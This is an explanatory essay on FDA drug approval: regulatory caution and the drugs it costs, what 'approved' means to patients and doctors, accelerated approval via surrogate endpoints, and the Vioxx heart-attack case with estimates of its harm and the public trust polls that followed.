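Miller argues that this motive makes the FDA too slow. A false approval produces victims, newspaper stories and congressional investigations, and can end the career of the official responsible. A false rejection is "usually a nonevent", because the people who would have benefited don't know who they are. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the libertarian FEE, describes them as lying in an "invisible graveyard". In the 1970s FDA Commissioner Schmidt told Congress that the agency could not find a single hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug. Hearings criticizing approvals were so common that the agency had not tried to count them.

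Between 1968 and 1972, the FDA approved no new drugs for heart and circulatory disease. Agency staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block such drugs distrusted whatever companies said and thought there were enough drugs already.

The bias can change, though. In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer organized to demand faster access to medicines, which made the harm of refusal very visible. They attacked the FDA's moral reputation, and Carpenter judges that this was "far more powerful than drug lag criticism" in changing the agency's behavior. The FDA let some patients have experimental drugs and accepted quicker measures of success in trials. Asterisk's reviewer, who used to work at the FDA, says it has lately been the fastest drug regulator in the world. But this kind of pressure only works when people know what they are missing, so it can't help with drugs that no company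 ever developed.

### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to count those missing drugs. He first looked for the waste that the 1962 law was supposed to prevent. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug should have started high and fallen as doctors found out. Peltzman compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, either before or after the law. He concluded that doctors had not been wasting much money.

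Peltzman then estimated how many new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) companies would have introduced if earlier market trends had continued. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives his estimate as 41 a year, compared with about 16 under the law. Peltzman put the annual savings on ineffective drugs at roughly $100 million, against losses of $300 million to $400 million from the lost drugs and information and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases. His safety figures were much more speculative, but he suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

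Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings that year, partly to discredit this work. FDA witnesses said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which Peltzman had already allowed for, and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman later replied that the agency's ratings of importance were subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a decline. Nelson repeatedly challenged him to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman refused because he was not a pharmacologist, and said that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed.

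The pharmacologist William Wardell compared American and British drug approvals from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious. For example, British doctors had two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that suited some patients with asthma who could not tolerate the one similar drug sold in America. Seidman notes that other side effects of the two drugs became known after Britain introduced them. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau took back its earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing, and called any delay an inevitable result of the legal standards.

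Peltzman's argument seems weakest in assuming that doctors find out when a drug doesn't work. The expert panels that reviewed the older drugs rejected most of the makers' claims for lack of evidence, and doctors had been prescribing many of those drugs for years. Grennan and Town found practically no sign that European hospitals learned about stents just by using them. If doctors weren't learning either, steady demand for a drug would not show that it worked. Peltzman also checked drug sales against the American Medical Association's ratings. Drugs the association called ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before, which is hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

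The law probably reduced the number of new drugs a good deal, but it is much less clear how many useful ones it prevented. An economist who worked for a government review panel in the 1970s thought the evidence could not establish the law's overall effect on consumers. Later changes are somewhat easier to study. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, and *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that this raised consumer welfare by $5 billion to $19 billion. For stents, Grennan and Town found that Europe's testing requirement was too lax, but they could not distinguish the American one from the best possible requirement.

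### Calculating how cautious to be

Rather than ask whether the FDA is too cautious in general, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict it should be for each disease. They chose the trial size and the passing threshold that make the expected harm to patients as small as possible:

expected harm = P(useless) × α × C₁ + P(works) × β × C₂ + harm from the trial itself.

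Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β is the chance that an effective one fails. C₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug with side effects, and C₂ is the harm from rejecting an effective one. Both harms are estimates from American data on death and disability, on a per-patient scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. Side effects scored 0.07 for every disease.

| Disease | Severity | Best α |
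|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The usual α is 2.5% for all of them, so by this calculation the FDA is far too strict about pancreatic cancer and too lenient about prostate cancer. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version, gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

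It is hard to dispute that a dying patient with no other treatment should accept more risk of a useless drug. The numbers are much less certain, because they assume that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If 60% worked, the best α for pancreatic cancer would be 51.2%. If only 10% worked, as in the earlier illustration of two trials, the same equations give about 4%, which is not far from what the FDA already uses.

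The calculation also leaves out reputation. If the FDA used the 27.9% threshold for pancreatic cancer and only 10% of the candidates worked, about 28% of the drugs it approved would be effective. Patients with other diseases would see the same word, "approved", and might not know that it means something weaker for pancreatic cancer. An agency could label such drugs differently, but then patients would have to understand the label.

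The FDA has since drafted guidance on using Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence, as the main basis for judging a drug. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a comment on a statistics blog, the draft's first proposed approach to designing such trials still calibrates them to their false positive rate.

### Whether caution is evidence of accuracy

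Carpenter's reviewers disagree about what his history reveals. Whittington admires the scholarship and reads the book as a story of officials extending their own reach. He contrasts this with capture theory, the view that regulation often serves the regulated companies. Miller is harsher, and says in Issues in Science and Technology that his years at the FDA taught him how far regulators pursue bigger budgets and more responsibilities at the public's expense. He also accuses Carpenter of condemning political interference under George W. Bush while neglecting similar cases from the Clinton years.

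Miller's most useful criticism is that Carpenter ignores information cascades, in which people accept a claim because others keep repeating it. His example is the belief that the FDA is too friendly to industry, which he thinks is false. But the belief that the FDA generally gets things right could have spread the same way, as people retold the thalidomide story for decades.

The thalidomide story isn't evidence that the agency was good at judging drugs rather than merely reluctant to approve them. An agency that refuses 90% of harmful drugs and 10% of good ones would be just as likely to refuse thalidomide as an agency that refuses 90% of both, so by Goldman's arithmetic the refusal is no evidence of which one Americans had. If half of all candidates are good, 90% of the drugs the first agency approves are good, compared with 50% for the second. A patient therefore learns nothing about a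 drug from the second agency's approval. The two agencies differ only in how often they refuse good drugs, and the public rarely sees a good drug refused.

The real FDA differs from the reluctant agency, at least when it shows caution by asking for better trials. In the earlier illustration, a second trial screened out nearly all the useless drugs that had passed the first, but it also roughly doubled the share of rejected drugs that work, from 1.1% to 2.1%. This kind of caution makes approval more reliable, so the agency's fear of embarrassment helps patients who take approved drugs, but it hurts patients still waiting for a treatment. An official who blocks heart drugs for four years because he distrusts companies also looks cautious, but he doesn't make the approved drugs more reliable.

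To tell which kind of caution an agency practices, an outsider has to find out what happened to the drugs it refused. This usually means looking at a country that allowed them, as Wardell did with Britain. Such comparisons are possible only while regulators in different countries make different decisions.

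## What people think approval means

When the FDA approves a drug, it has judged that the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use and group of patients, based on the evidence available at the time. It may accept a serious risk in a drug for a deadly disease with no other treatment, but is less likely to accept one in a preventive medicine for healthy people. In its guidance *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the agency says some uncertainty at approval is inevitable, for instance about how often rare side effects occur or whether a drug keeps working in the long term.

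Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* that a drug doesn't have to be better than existing treatments, or have a large effect, to be approved. It also doesn't have to help most of the people who take it. An advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor claimed that it cut the risk of stroke by nearly half. Over four years the risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, so about 13 in every 1,000 patients avoided a stroke by taking the drug.

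Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) describe the approval of the sleeping pill Rozerem in *The Drug Facts Box*. After about 3,500 patients had taken the drug in studies, the leader of the FDA's review team concluded that its effect was statistically significant but "of marginal clinical significance". The FDA approved it anyway, and the label did not mention the concern.

### What the public and doctors believe

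Many Americans think approval means much more than this. In 2011 the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin published an online study of 2,944 adults. Of these, 39% believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, 2011), and a quarter believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011).

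FDA researchers later surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,744 adults, as Brennan (2019) reports in *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals*. More than half knew that approval means the benefits outweigh the risks. But only 25% understood that an approved drug will not necessarily help most people who use it, and 17.5% thought it would cure their condition. The two studies asked different questions, so the second isn't an exact replication, but their results are consistent.

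People who depend on new drugs can also misunderstand what approval means. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American breast cancer patients. Many gave roughly the legal definition, but others assumed that an approved drug "helps most people" or works better than the standard treatment. Few knew there is more than one route to approval. The researchers recruited through support groups, whose members may well be better informed than most patients.

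Patients may not be able to rely on their doctors to know these details. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 509 internists, cardiologists and oncologists for *Physicians' Perspectives On FDA Regulation Of Drugs And Medical Devices*. Only 41% reported at least a moderate understanding of how the FDA approves drugs. Pharmacists may understand the basics better. In *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 91% of respondents knew that approval typically means the benefits outweigh the harms. However, fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists invited took part, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject.

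### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Even someone who knows the legal definition of "approved" can't tell from the word how strong the evidence for a drug is. That depends heavily on what the trials measured. A clinical endpoint is an effect on how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for one, such as a blood value or the size of a tumor on a scan. Researchers can usually measure a surrogate sooner, which makes trials shorter and cheaper.

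A surrogate can be correlated with the outcome patients care about without reliably showing whether a drug improves that outcome. Patients with smaller tumors may live longer on average, but a drug that shrinks tumors could still fail to prolong life if, for example, the tumors soon grow back or the side effects kill some patients. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, call a surrogate validated when there is good evidence that a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the effect on the clinical endpoint. LDL cholesterol is one example, because lowering it lowers the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA accepts validated surrogates for ordinary approval.

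Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, has a looser standard. A drug for a serious condition can qualify based on its effect on a surrogate measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

This gamble has often succeeded. Early HIV drugs and the leukemia drug imatinib reached patients this way. Kaltenboeck and her coauthors cite an estimate that accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, and about half became full approvals, typically after about three years.

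Other drugs turned out not to help. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer, based on a modest effect on tumor growth. The confirmatory trial did not show that women lived longer, and the drug had life-threatening side effects, so the FDA revoked its approval for that use in 2011. According to Wang and colleagues, later trials found no benefit for about a quarter of the cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020.

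Confirmatory trials can also run late. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. That year, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, Congress let the FDA require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before approval and made it easier to withdraw drugs that fail theirs.

Ordinary approvals vary a lot too. Among new cancer drugs approved from 2006 to 2023, fewer than a third had evidence that patients lived longer. The others may still prolong life, but nobody had shown it. Accelerated approvals made up only 29% of the total, so most of the drugs without this evidence must have received ordinary approval. The share of drugs approved without a comparison group in any of their trials also rose, from about 4% in 1995–1997 to 17% in 2015–2017. So the FDA has "approved" both giredestrant,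 which researchers compared with standard treatment in more than 4,000 breast cancer patients, and tarlatamab, a lung cancer drug whose main trial had no comparison group.

### Whether approval should come in grades

The word "approved" is easy to use because it leaves out the endpoint, the size of the effect and the number of trials. A patient who sees none of these details may assume the evidence is better than it is. The word is least useful for choosing between two approved drugs, since it applies to both.

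One remedy would be to have several grades of approval. The FDA already does something like this. It requires weaker evidence for accelerated approval than for ordinary approval, as it did for emergency authorizations during the pandemic. But patients would have to understand the grades, and experiments suggest that they often wouldn't.

The best-studied example is the term "breakthrough therapy". The FDA gives a drug this designation when preliminary evidence in patients suggests that it may be substantially better than existing treatments, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*. The designation speeds up development and review, but does not mean that the drug has been proved to work. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015) showed each of 597 people one of five descriptions of a drug. One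 gave only the facts, one added the word "promising", and one added the word "breakthrough". The other two explained the drug's approval status. One did so tentatively, using the FDA's own label wording that approval "may be contingent" on further evidence, and the other did so definitively, changing "may be" to "is".

LabMedica reports that 31% of those who read "breakthrough" wrongly believed the drug was proven to save lives. The figure was 16% among those who read the tentative explanation and 10% among those who read the definitive one. The researchers also asked people to choose between a drug called a "breakthrough" and one described as meeting the criteria for that title, and 92% chose the first.

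Doctors responded similarly. In a survey described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (2016), 94% preferred a breakthrough drug to one with promising early results that had not been shown to improve survival or symptoms. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the title at least reveals that FDA staff found the early evidence impressive. It is harder to defend the 77% who thought the title meant there was "high-quality evidence" that the drug beat existing treatments, a figure from Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers?*

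People may also misread a grade that sounds weaker than "approved". In 2024 Luke Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,597 people who had been treated for cancer about "conditional approval", which proposed legislation would create for drugs with less evidence behind them. Participants read the proposal's disclaimer that the drug had not received full approval and might lose its conditional approval at short notice. Even so, 56% believed that researchers had extensively tested whether the drug worked, and 58% thought it would control their cancer, as Craven (2026) reports in *Study*. They might have been even more confident without the disclaimer, but many still misunderstood after reading it.

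Conditional approval could also make the missing evidence harder to collect. When no effective treatment was available, 56% said they would probably join a clinical trial, but only 37% said so when they could get a conditionally approved drug instead.

### Adding a short statement of limits

The other remedy is to keep the yes-or-no verdict and add a sentence or two about what remains uncertain. Schwartz and Woloshin tested this in their 2011 study by asking people to choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first got no explanation, the second read that surrogate outcomes do not always translate into benefits for patients, and the third read the same explanation plus advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks.

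The researchers then randomized everyone again and asked them to choose between two equally effective heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one approved eight years earlier. This time the explanation was "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs", and the advice was to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

| Share choosing the less uncertain drug | No explanation | Explanation |
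|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% |
| Older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% |

Adding the advice made no difference to either choice. The explanation alone had a large effect for a single sentence, changing the decision of about one person in eight for the cholesterol drugs and one in five for the heartburn drugs. The choices were hypothetical, though, and real patients usually have a doctor's recommendation to consider. If their doctor recommended the drug that only lowered cholesterol, 58% of those who had read the explanation said they would ask for the other drug, compared with 49% of those who had not.

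The wording probably matters a lot. Schwartz and Woloshin's explanations described a gap in the evidence, while the conditional approval disclaimer described only the drug's legal status. A reader who learns that the FDA might withdraw a drug could easily assume, correctly, that this is true of every drug.

The FDA now requires the labels of drugs with accelerated approval to describe the uncertainty about their benefits. This is sensible, but the labels are long documents for professionals, and they omit much of what the agency knows. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of new cancer drugs in which the labels left out more than half of the doubts that the agency's reviewers had thought important.

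Schwartz and Woloshin also designed the drug facts box, a one-page table of what happened to patients with and without a drug. Their box for Abilify shows that when it was added to antidepressants, an extra 11% of patients responded well and an extra 21% developed severe restlessness. In a randomized trial of 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with facts boxes chose the objectively better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertisements.

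Most of this evidence comes from the box's inventors, who disclosed that they had co-founded and held shares in a company, Informulary. More trials by other people would be useful. In 2013 the FDA wanted another three to five years to study the idea. In July 2026 Wang and her coauthors, who include Woloshin, were still urging regulators to adopt such formats.

In studies that Wang and her coauthors cite, admitting uncertainty slightly reduced trust in particular numbers but not necessarily in the source. This may partly reassure an agency that worries about weakening trust in its verdicts. A yes-or-no verdict with a short statement of its limits therefore looks better than a set of grades. People who ignore the statement can still use the verdict, and some who consider it will make better choices.

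They would still depend on experts to decide which limits to mention, or which trials and outcomes to put in a box. Reviewers can only describe the gaps they know about. If a new drug has a danger nobody suspects, they can offer at most a general warning that the drug is new.

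## Vioxx and the correction of a mistaken approval

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 despite signs that it might cause heart attacks. It stayed on sale for more than five years, and about 20 million people took it. People can rely on an approval only if whoever grants it keeps looking for mistakes afterward and corrects them, and the FDA was slow to do either with Vioxx.

### A painkiller that spared the stomach

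Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 leaves the stomach less protected and can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Merck's Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocked mainly COX-2, so it appealed as a drug that might be easier on the stomach. *The Hidden Lesson of the Vioxx Fiasco* (Steinzor and Clune, 2005) points out that nobody ever showed it relieved pain better than the older drugs. By one estimate, stomach and bowel complications from those drugs killed 16,500 Americans a year. The FDA gave Vioxx a fast six-month review and approved it on May 20, 1999.

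COX-1 helps blood to clot and COX-2 helps to prevent clots, so a drug like Vioxx that blocks only COX-2 might cause the clots that lead to heart attacks and strokes. In Merck's trials before approval, 0.74% of patients on Vioxx had a heart or circulatory problem, compared with 0.24% on a placebo. These trials were small and short, and an FDA reviewer wrote that it would take more data to know whether Vioxx had caused these problems.

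### The VIGOR trial and the naproxen theory

Merck had started a larger trial, VIGOR, in January 1999 to test whether Vioxx was safer for the stomach. The results were in by March 2000, ten months after the approval, according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months, according to *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000). The patients on Vioxx took 50 mg a day, twice the maximum dose approved for long-term use.

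Vioxx did protect the stomach. Patients taking it had 2.1 ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Steinzor and Clune estimate that if 1,000 patients took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year, there would be 24 fewer stomach events, about eight of them serious, and six more heart attacks. About a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, while most people recover fully from the stomach problems. That is a poor trade for most patients, and only a minority of Vioxx users needed the stomach protection.

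The journal article made this easy to miss. It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen (0.5), but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx (0.2). Stated the usual way, heart attacks were about five times as common on Vioxx. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, finds no good reason for reversing the comparison.

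VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favored the second explanation, because naproxen has an effect on clotting similar to aspirin's. Merck had earlier assumed that aspirin cuts heart attacks by 25% to 30%. If naproxen also cut them by 30%, patients taking it would have 0.7 times the normal risk. Patients on Vioxx had five times the risk of patients on naproxen, so their risk would still be 3.5 times normal. Naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain the whole difference.

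The trial included few heart attacks, though, so the fivefold figure was very uncertain. The confidence interval extended down to a ratio of about 1.4, which naproxen would explain if it cut the risk of heart attack by 30%. Merck's theory was therefore possible, but the result was much easier to explain if Vioxx was harmful. Shari Targum, an FDA consultant, noted in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory.

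### Two years to change a label

Merck told its sales staff to avoid discussing VIGOR with doctors. It gave them a "Cardiovascular Card" that used short pre-approval trials to claim that patients on Vioxx were half as likely to have a heart attack as patients on a placebo. The FDA sent Merck a warning letter for promoting the naproxen theory without admitting that the theory was unproven and that Vioxx itself might be the cause.

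The agency also wanted to put the heart risk in the "warnings" section of the drug's label, but it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The company had forecast that a warning would cost it $500 million in sales, and it wanted the less prominent "precautions" section. Merck resisted for about six months before the FDA gave in, and the label changed in April 2002. David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, later said the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

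Graham had meanwhile begun studying the question with Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan, using the records of about 1.4 million patients. The published version, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), found that the odds of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death were about 1.6 times as high for people taking Vioxx as for people taking Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug. At high doses of Vioxx they were 3.6 times as high, though this estimate came from just ten cases. The paper also found no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

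Graham says managers threatened to stop him presenting the study at a conference in August 2004 unless he changed his conclusions. According to the FDA, he revised them voluntarily after colleagues questioned them.

### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The decisive evidence came from a trial about something else. Merck was testing whether Vioxx could stop polyps from returning in the large bowel, and this trial, APPROVe, compared the drug with a placebo. An effect of naproxen could not explain the result this time. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, counted the confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other problems linked to blood clots:

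| | Vioxx, 25 mg a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with an event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck took Vioxx off the market worldwide on September 30, 2004. News On 6 reports that Merck's president told the Senate the company had acted within four days.

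Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months. If Vioxx were dangerous only after that, people who had taken it for a few months would have had little to fear. But few patients had events in the first 18 months, so the trial could easily have missed an early difference. The excess heart attacks in VIGOR had also appeared much sooner, though at a higher dose. A later analysis with longer follow-up, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found that the relative risk changed little over time and that the data were compatible with an early increase.

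So it was Merck, not the FDA, that corrected the mistake. According to Graham, senior FDA managers met a week before the withdrawal and saw no safety problem with Vioxx that still needed attention. The agency was firmer after the withdrawal. In February 2005 its outside advisers favored letting Vioxx return, but in April the FDA indicated that Merck would have a hard time bringing it back (Angell 2012, *Dangerous Drugstore*). It also asked Pfizer to withdraw a similar drug, Bextra, and put a strong warning on Celebrex.

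### How many people Vioxx harmed

On November 18, 2004, Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Steinzor and Clune, like many others, describe these as heart attacks or strokes, but Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, did not include strokes. The calculation has a simple form:

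extra cases = years of use × normal yearly risk × (relative risk − 1).

Graham used relative risks from Merck's own trials, 5 for the high dose (VIGOR) and 2 for the standard dose (APPROVe). High doses made up 17.6% of prescriptions, so the relative risk minus 1 averages 0.176 × 4 + 0.824 × 1, or about 1.53. The normal risk, from other studies of people taking painkillers, was 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 a year. Pharmacies had filled 106.7 million prescriptions. If each lasted about 25 days, patients took the drug for 7.3 million years in total. Multiplying those years by the normal risk and by 1.53 reproduces Graham's range almost exactly.

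The range reflects only the uncertainty about the normal risk. If the relative risk for the standard dose also varied across APPROVe's confidence interval, the estimate could be anywhere from about 50,000 to 220,000. The high-dose figure comes from comparing Vioxx with naproxen, so it would be too high if naproxen gave any protection. Graham also mentioned a much lower estimate of 28,000, based on the Kaiser study, and called it extremely conservative.

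Steven Galson, then head of the FDA's drug center, called the estimates "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. That seems much too harsh, since the method is standard and the risks came from randomized trials. Galson could fairly have said that the range was too narrow. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that senior FDA officials also tried to discredit Graham in anonymous calls to the group protecting him as a whistleblower. That is a bad way for an agency to answer a critic, whether or not his estimates were right.

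Estimates of deaths are even weaker. Graham thought that 30% to 40% of these people had died, which would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks but only 10,000 deaths. Neither VIGOR nor APPROVe found more cardiovascular deaths on Vioxx, though both had too few deaths to rule out a difference.

### Why trials before approval miss such harms

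Some side effects are too rare for a trial to catch. Suppose a side effect strikes a fraction p of patients. The chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This drops to 5% when np is about 3. If a trial of n patients finds no cases, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about

3/n,

with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Among 20 million users, that would be 20,000 cases. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the company would have to test 30,000 patients without seeing a case.

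Heart attacks are a different problem, because patients also have them without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would normally have one in a year. The table shows roughly how many patients a trial needs for a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

| Effect of the drug on heart attacks | Patients needed in each group for one year |
|---|---|
| Five times as many | 400 |
| Twice as many | 3,100 |
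| 50% more | 10,400 |

Doctors have even more trouble than researchers detecting an increase in heart attacks. A doctor with 100 such patients would expect one heart attack a year without the drug and two if it doubled the risk. That difference is too small to notice, and each heart attack would seem like ordinary bad luck. Thalidomide's harm was easier to catch because babies are so rarely born with hands attached to their shoulders that a few cases were enough to alarm people.

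For the same reason, the reports of side effects that doctors and patients send to regulators are little help when the side effect is a common illness. They also miss more than 90% of serious reactions, according to an estimate in the 2026 study *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*.

Trials can also leave out the people most at risk. The Vioxx trials largely excluded patients with heart disease, but *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 68.8% of older patients prescribed arthritis drugs in Western Australia in 2000 were also prescribed heart or circulatory drugs. In VIGOR, the 4% of patients with a history of heart trouble or stroke that would normally call for aspirin had 38% of the heart attacks, so a trial that excluded them would have recorded far fewer.

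### What better testing could not have fixed

These limits explain why the FDA could approve Vioxx without knowing that it was dangerous, but they don't explain why the drug stayed on sale for 54 months after the VIGOR results, out of about 64 months in total. A placebo-controlled trial designed to measure heart attacks could have started in 2000. Prospect also describes an earlier missed opportunity. FitzGerald, a researcher whose work for Merck had raised the concern, suggested that Merck and a competitor examine the risk, and both turned him down.

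Some information also reached the FDA late. In April 2001 Merck combined two trials of Vioxx in Alzheimer's disease and found significantly more deaths among patients taking it. *Reporting bias in medical research* says Merck did not tell the FDA or publish the finding in good time, and that articles on the trials called the drug "well tolerated". A report on another Merck trial, ADVANTAGE, left out some patients' deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes the report's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, as saying that Merck "designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and wrote the first draft.

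Replying for Merck in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" and said the company's marketing had been balanced and accurate. These claims are hard to reconcile with the Cardiovascular Card and the FDA's warning letter.

One philosophical analysis of the case puts most of the blame on how the research was organized, rather than on a few dishonest people. The company that stood to lose billions of dollars in sales also chose which trials to run, analyzed the results and helped write them up. Even honest employees might have been too quick to believe the naproxen theory. One proposed remedy is to have opposing groups of scientists argue for and against a drug before a panel of scientific judges, so that somebody always has a reason to look for harm.

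This would probably have helped with the Alzheimer's trials and with the way the VIGOR article presented its results. It is less clear that it would have made the FDA act sooner, since the agency already had the VIGOR data and an internal review that cast doubt on Merck's explanation. The FDA knew enough to act sooner, but it had little power over the label and did not press for a decisive trial. Withheld data made the case worse, but the most important result had been published in a leading medical journal.

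### How much confidence the FDA lost

Four national polls soon after the withdrawal measured Americans' confidence in the FDA to ensure that prescription drugs were safe. FDAnews' *Public Losing Confidence in FDA Oversight of Drug Safety* compares a Gallup poll with one by Lake, Snell, Perry and Associates. Fox News and Ipsos' *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* both report a third, by the Associated Press and Ipsos. The health policy foundation KFF conducted the fourth.

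| Poll | Highest answer | Middle answer | Lowest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, November 2004 | "great deal": 21% | moderate: 49% | "not much" or "none at all": 29% |
| AP-Ipsos, December 2004 | "very confident": about a quarter | "somewhat confident": about half | the rest |
| KFF, February 2005 | "very": 22% | "somewhat": 55% | "not too" or "not at all": 22% |
| Lake, early 2005 | "great deal": 14% | moderate: 48% | "not much" or "none at all": 37% |

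The drop from 21% to 14% is too big to be sampling error if Gallup also polled about 1,000 people. But different firms ran the two polls, and part of the drop could come from differences in question order or in how they chose people. The wording of the answer choices matters at least as much. In early 2005, 22% of people chose one of the low answers in KFF's poll and 37% did in Lake's. That gap is nearly twice the change between Gallup and Lake, which offered similar choices.

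The AP-Ipsos and KFF polls look steadier. Taken two months apart, both found that 77% of Americans were very or somewhat confident in the FDA. In the AP-Ipsos poll, the figure was 71% among people who had taken Vioxx, Celebrex or Bextra. Only 14% of people who had taken prescription drugs in the past year had asked a doctor or pharmacist to review their medicines since the withdrawal, although a third of those who had taken any of the three painkillers had.

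All four polls came after the withdrawal, so none measured what people thought before it. KFF did ask people how their confidence had changed over the past few years. In *Americans Value the Health Benefits of Prescription Drugs* (2005), 62% said it had stayed the same, 27% said it had fallen and 8% said it had risen. People often misremember their old opinions, but these answers suggest that confidence did fall modestly. The four polls were all taken within a few months, so they can't show how long the fall lasted.

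Most people had no way to know that the agency had spent two years on a label, and they went on trusting it much as before, so the 77% is not good news about the FDA. Confidence this stable helps a good agency survive a bad month, but it could also let a careless one go on for years before public opinion gave it a reason to improve.

### The repairs

Graham blamed the FDA's structure. The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, so its staff had to admit their own mistake in order to act, and the Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade them. He also objected that managers treated a drug as safe until there was 95% certainty that it was not. A strict standard protects patients when a company has to prove that its drug works, but it puts them at risk when somebody has to prove that a drug already on sale is harmful, because the necessary studies are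 so large.

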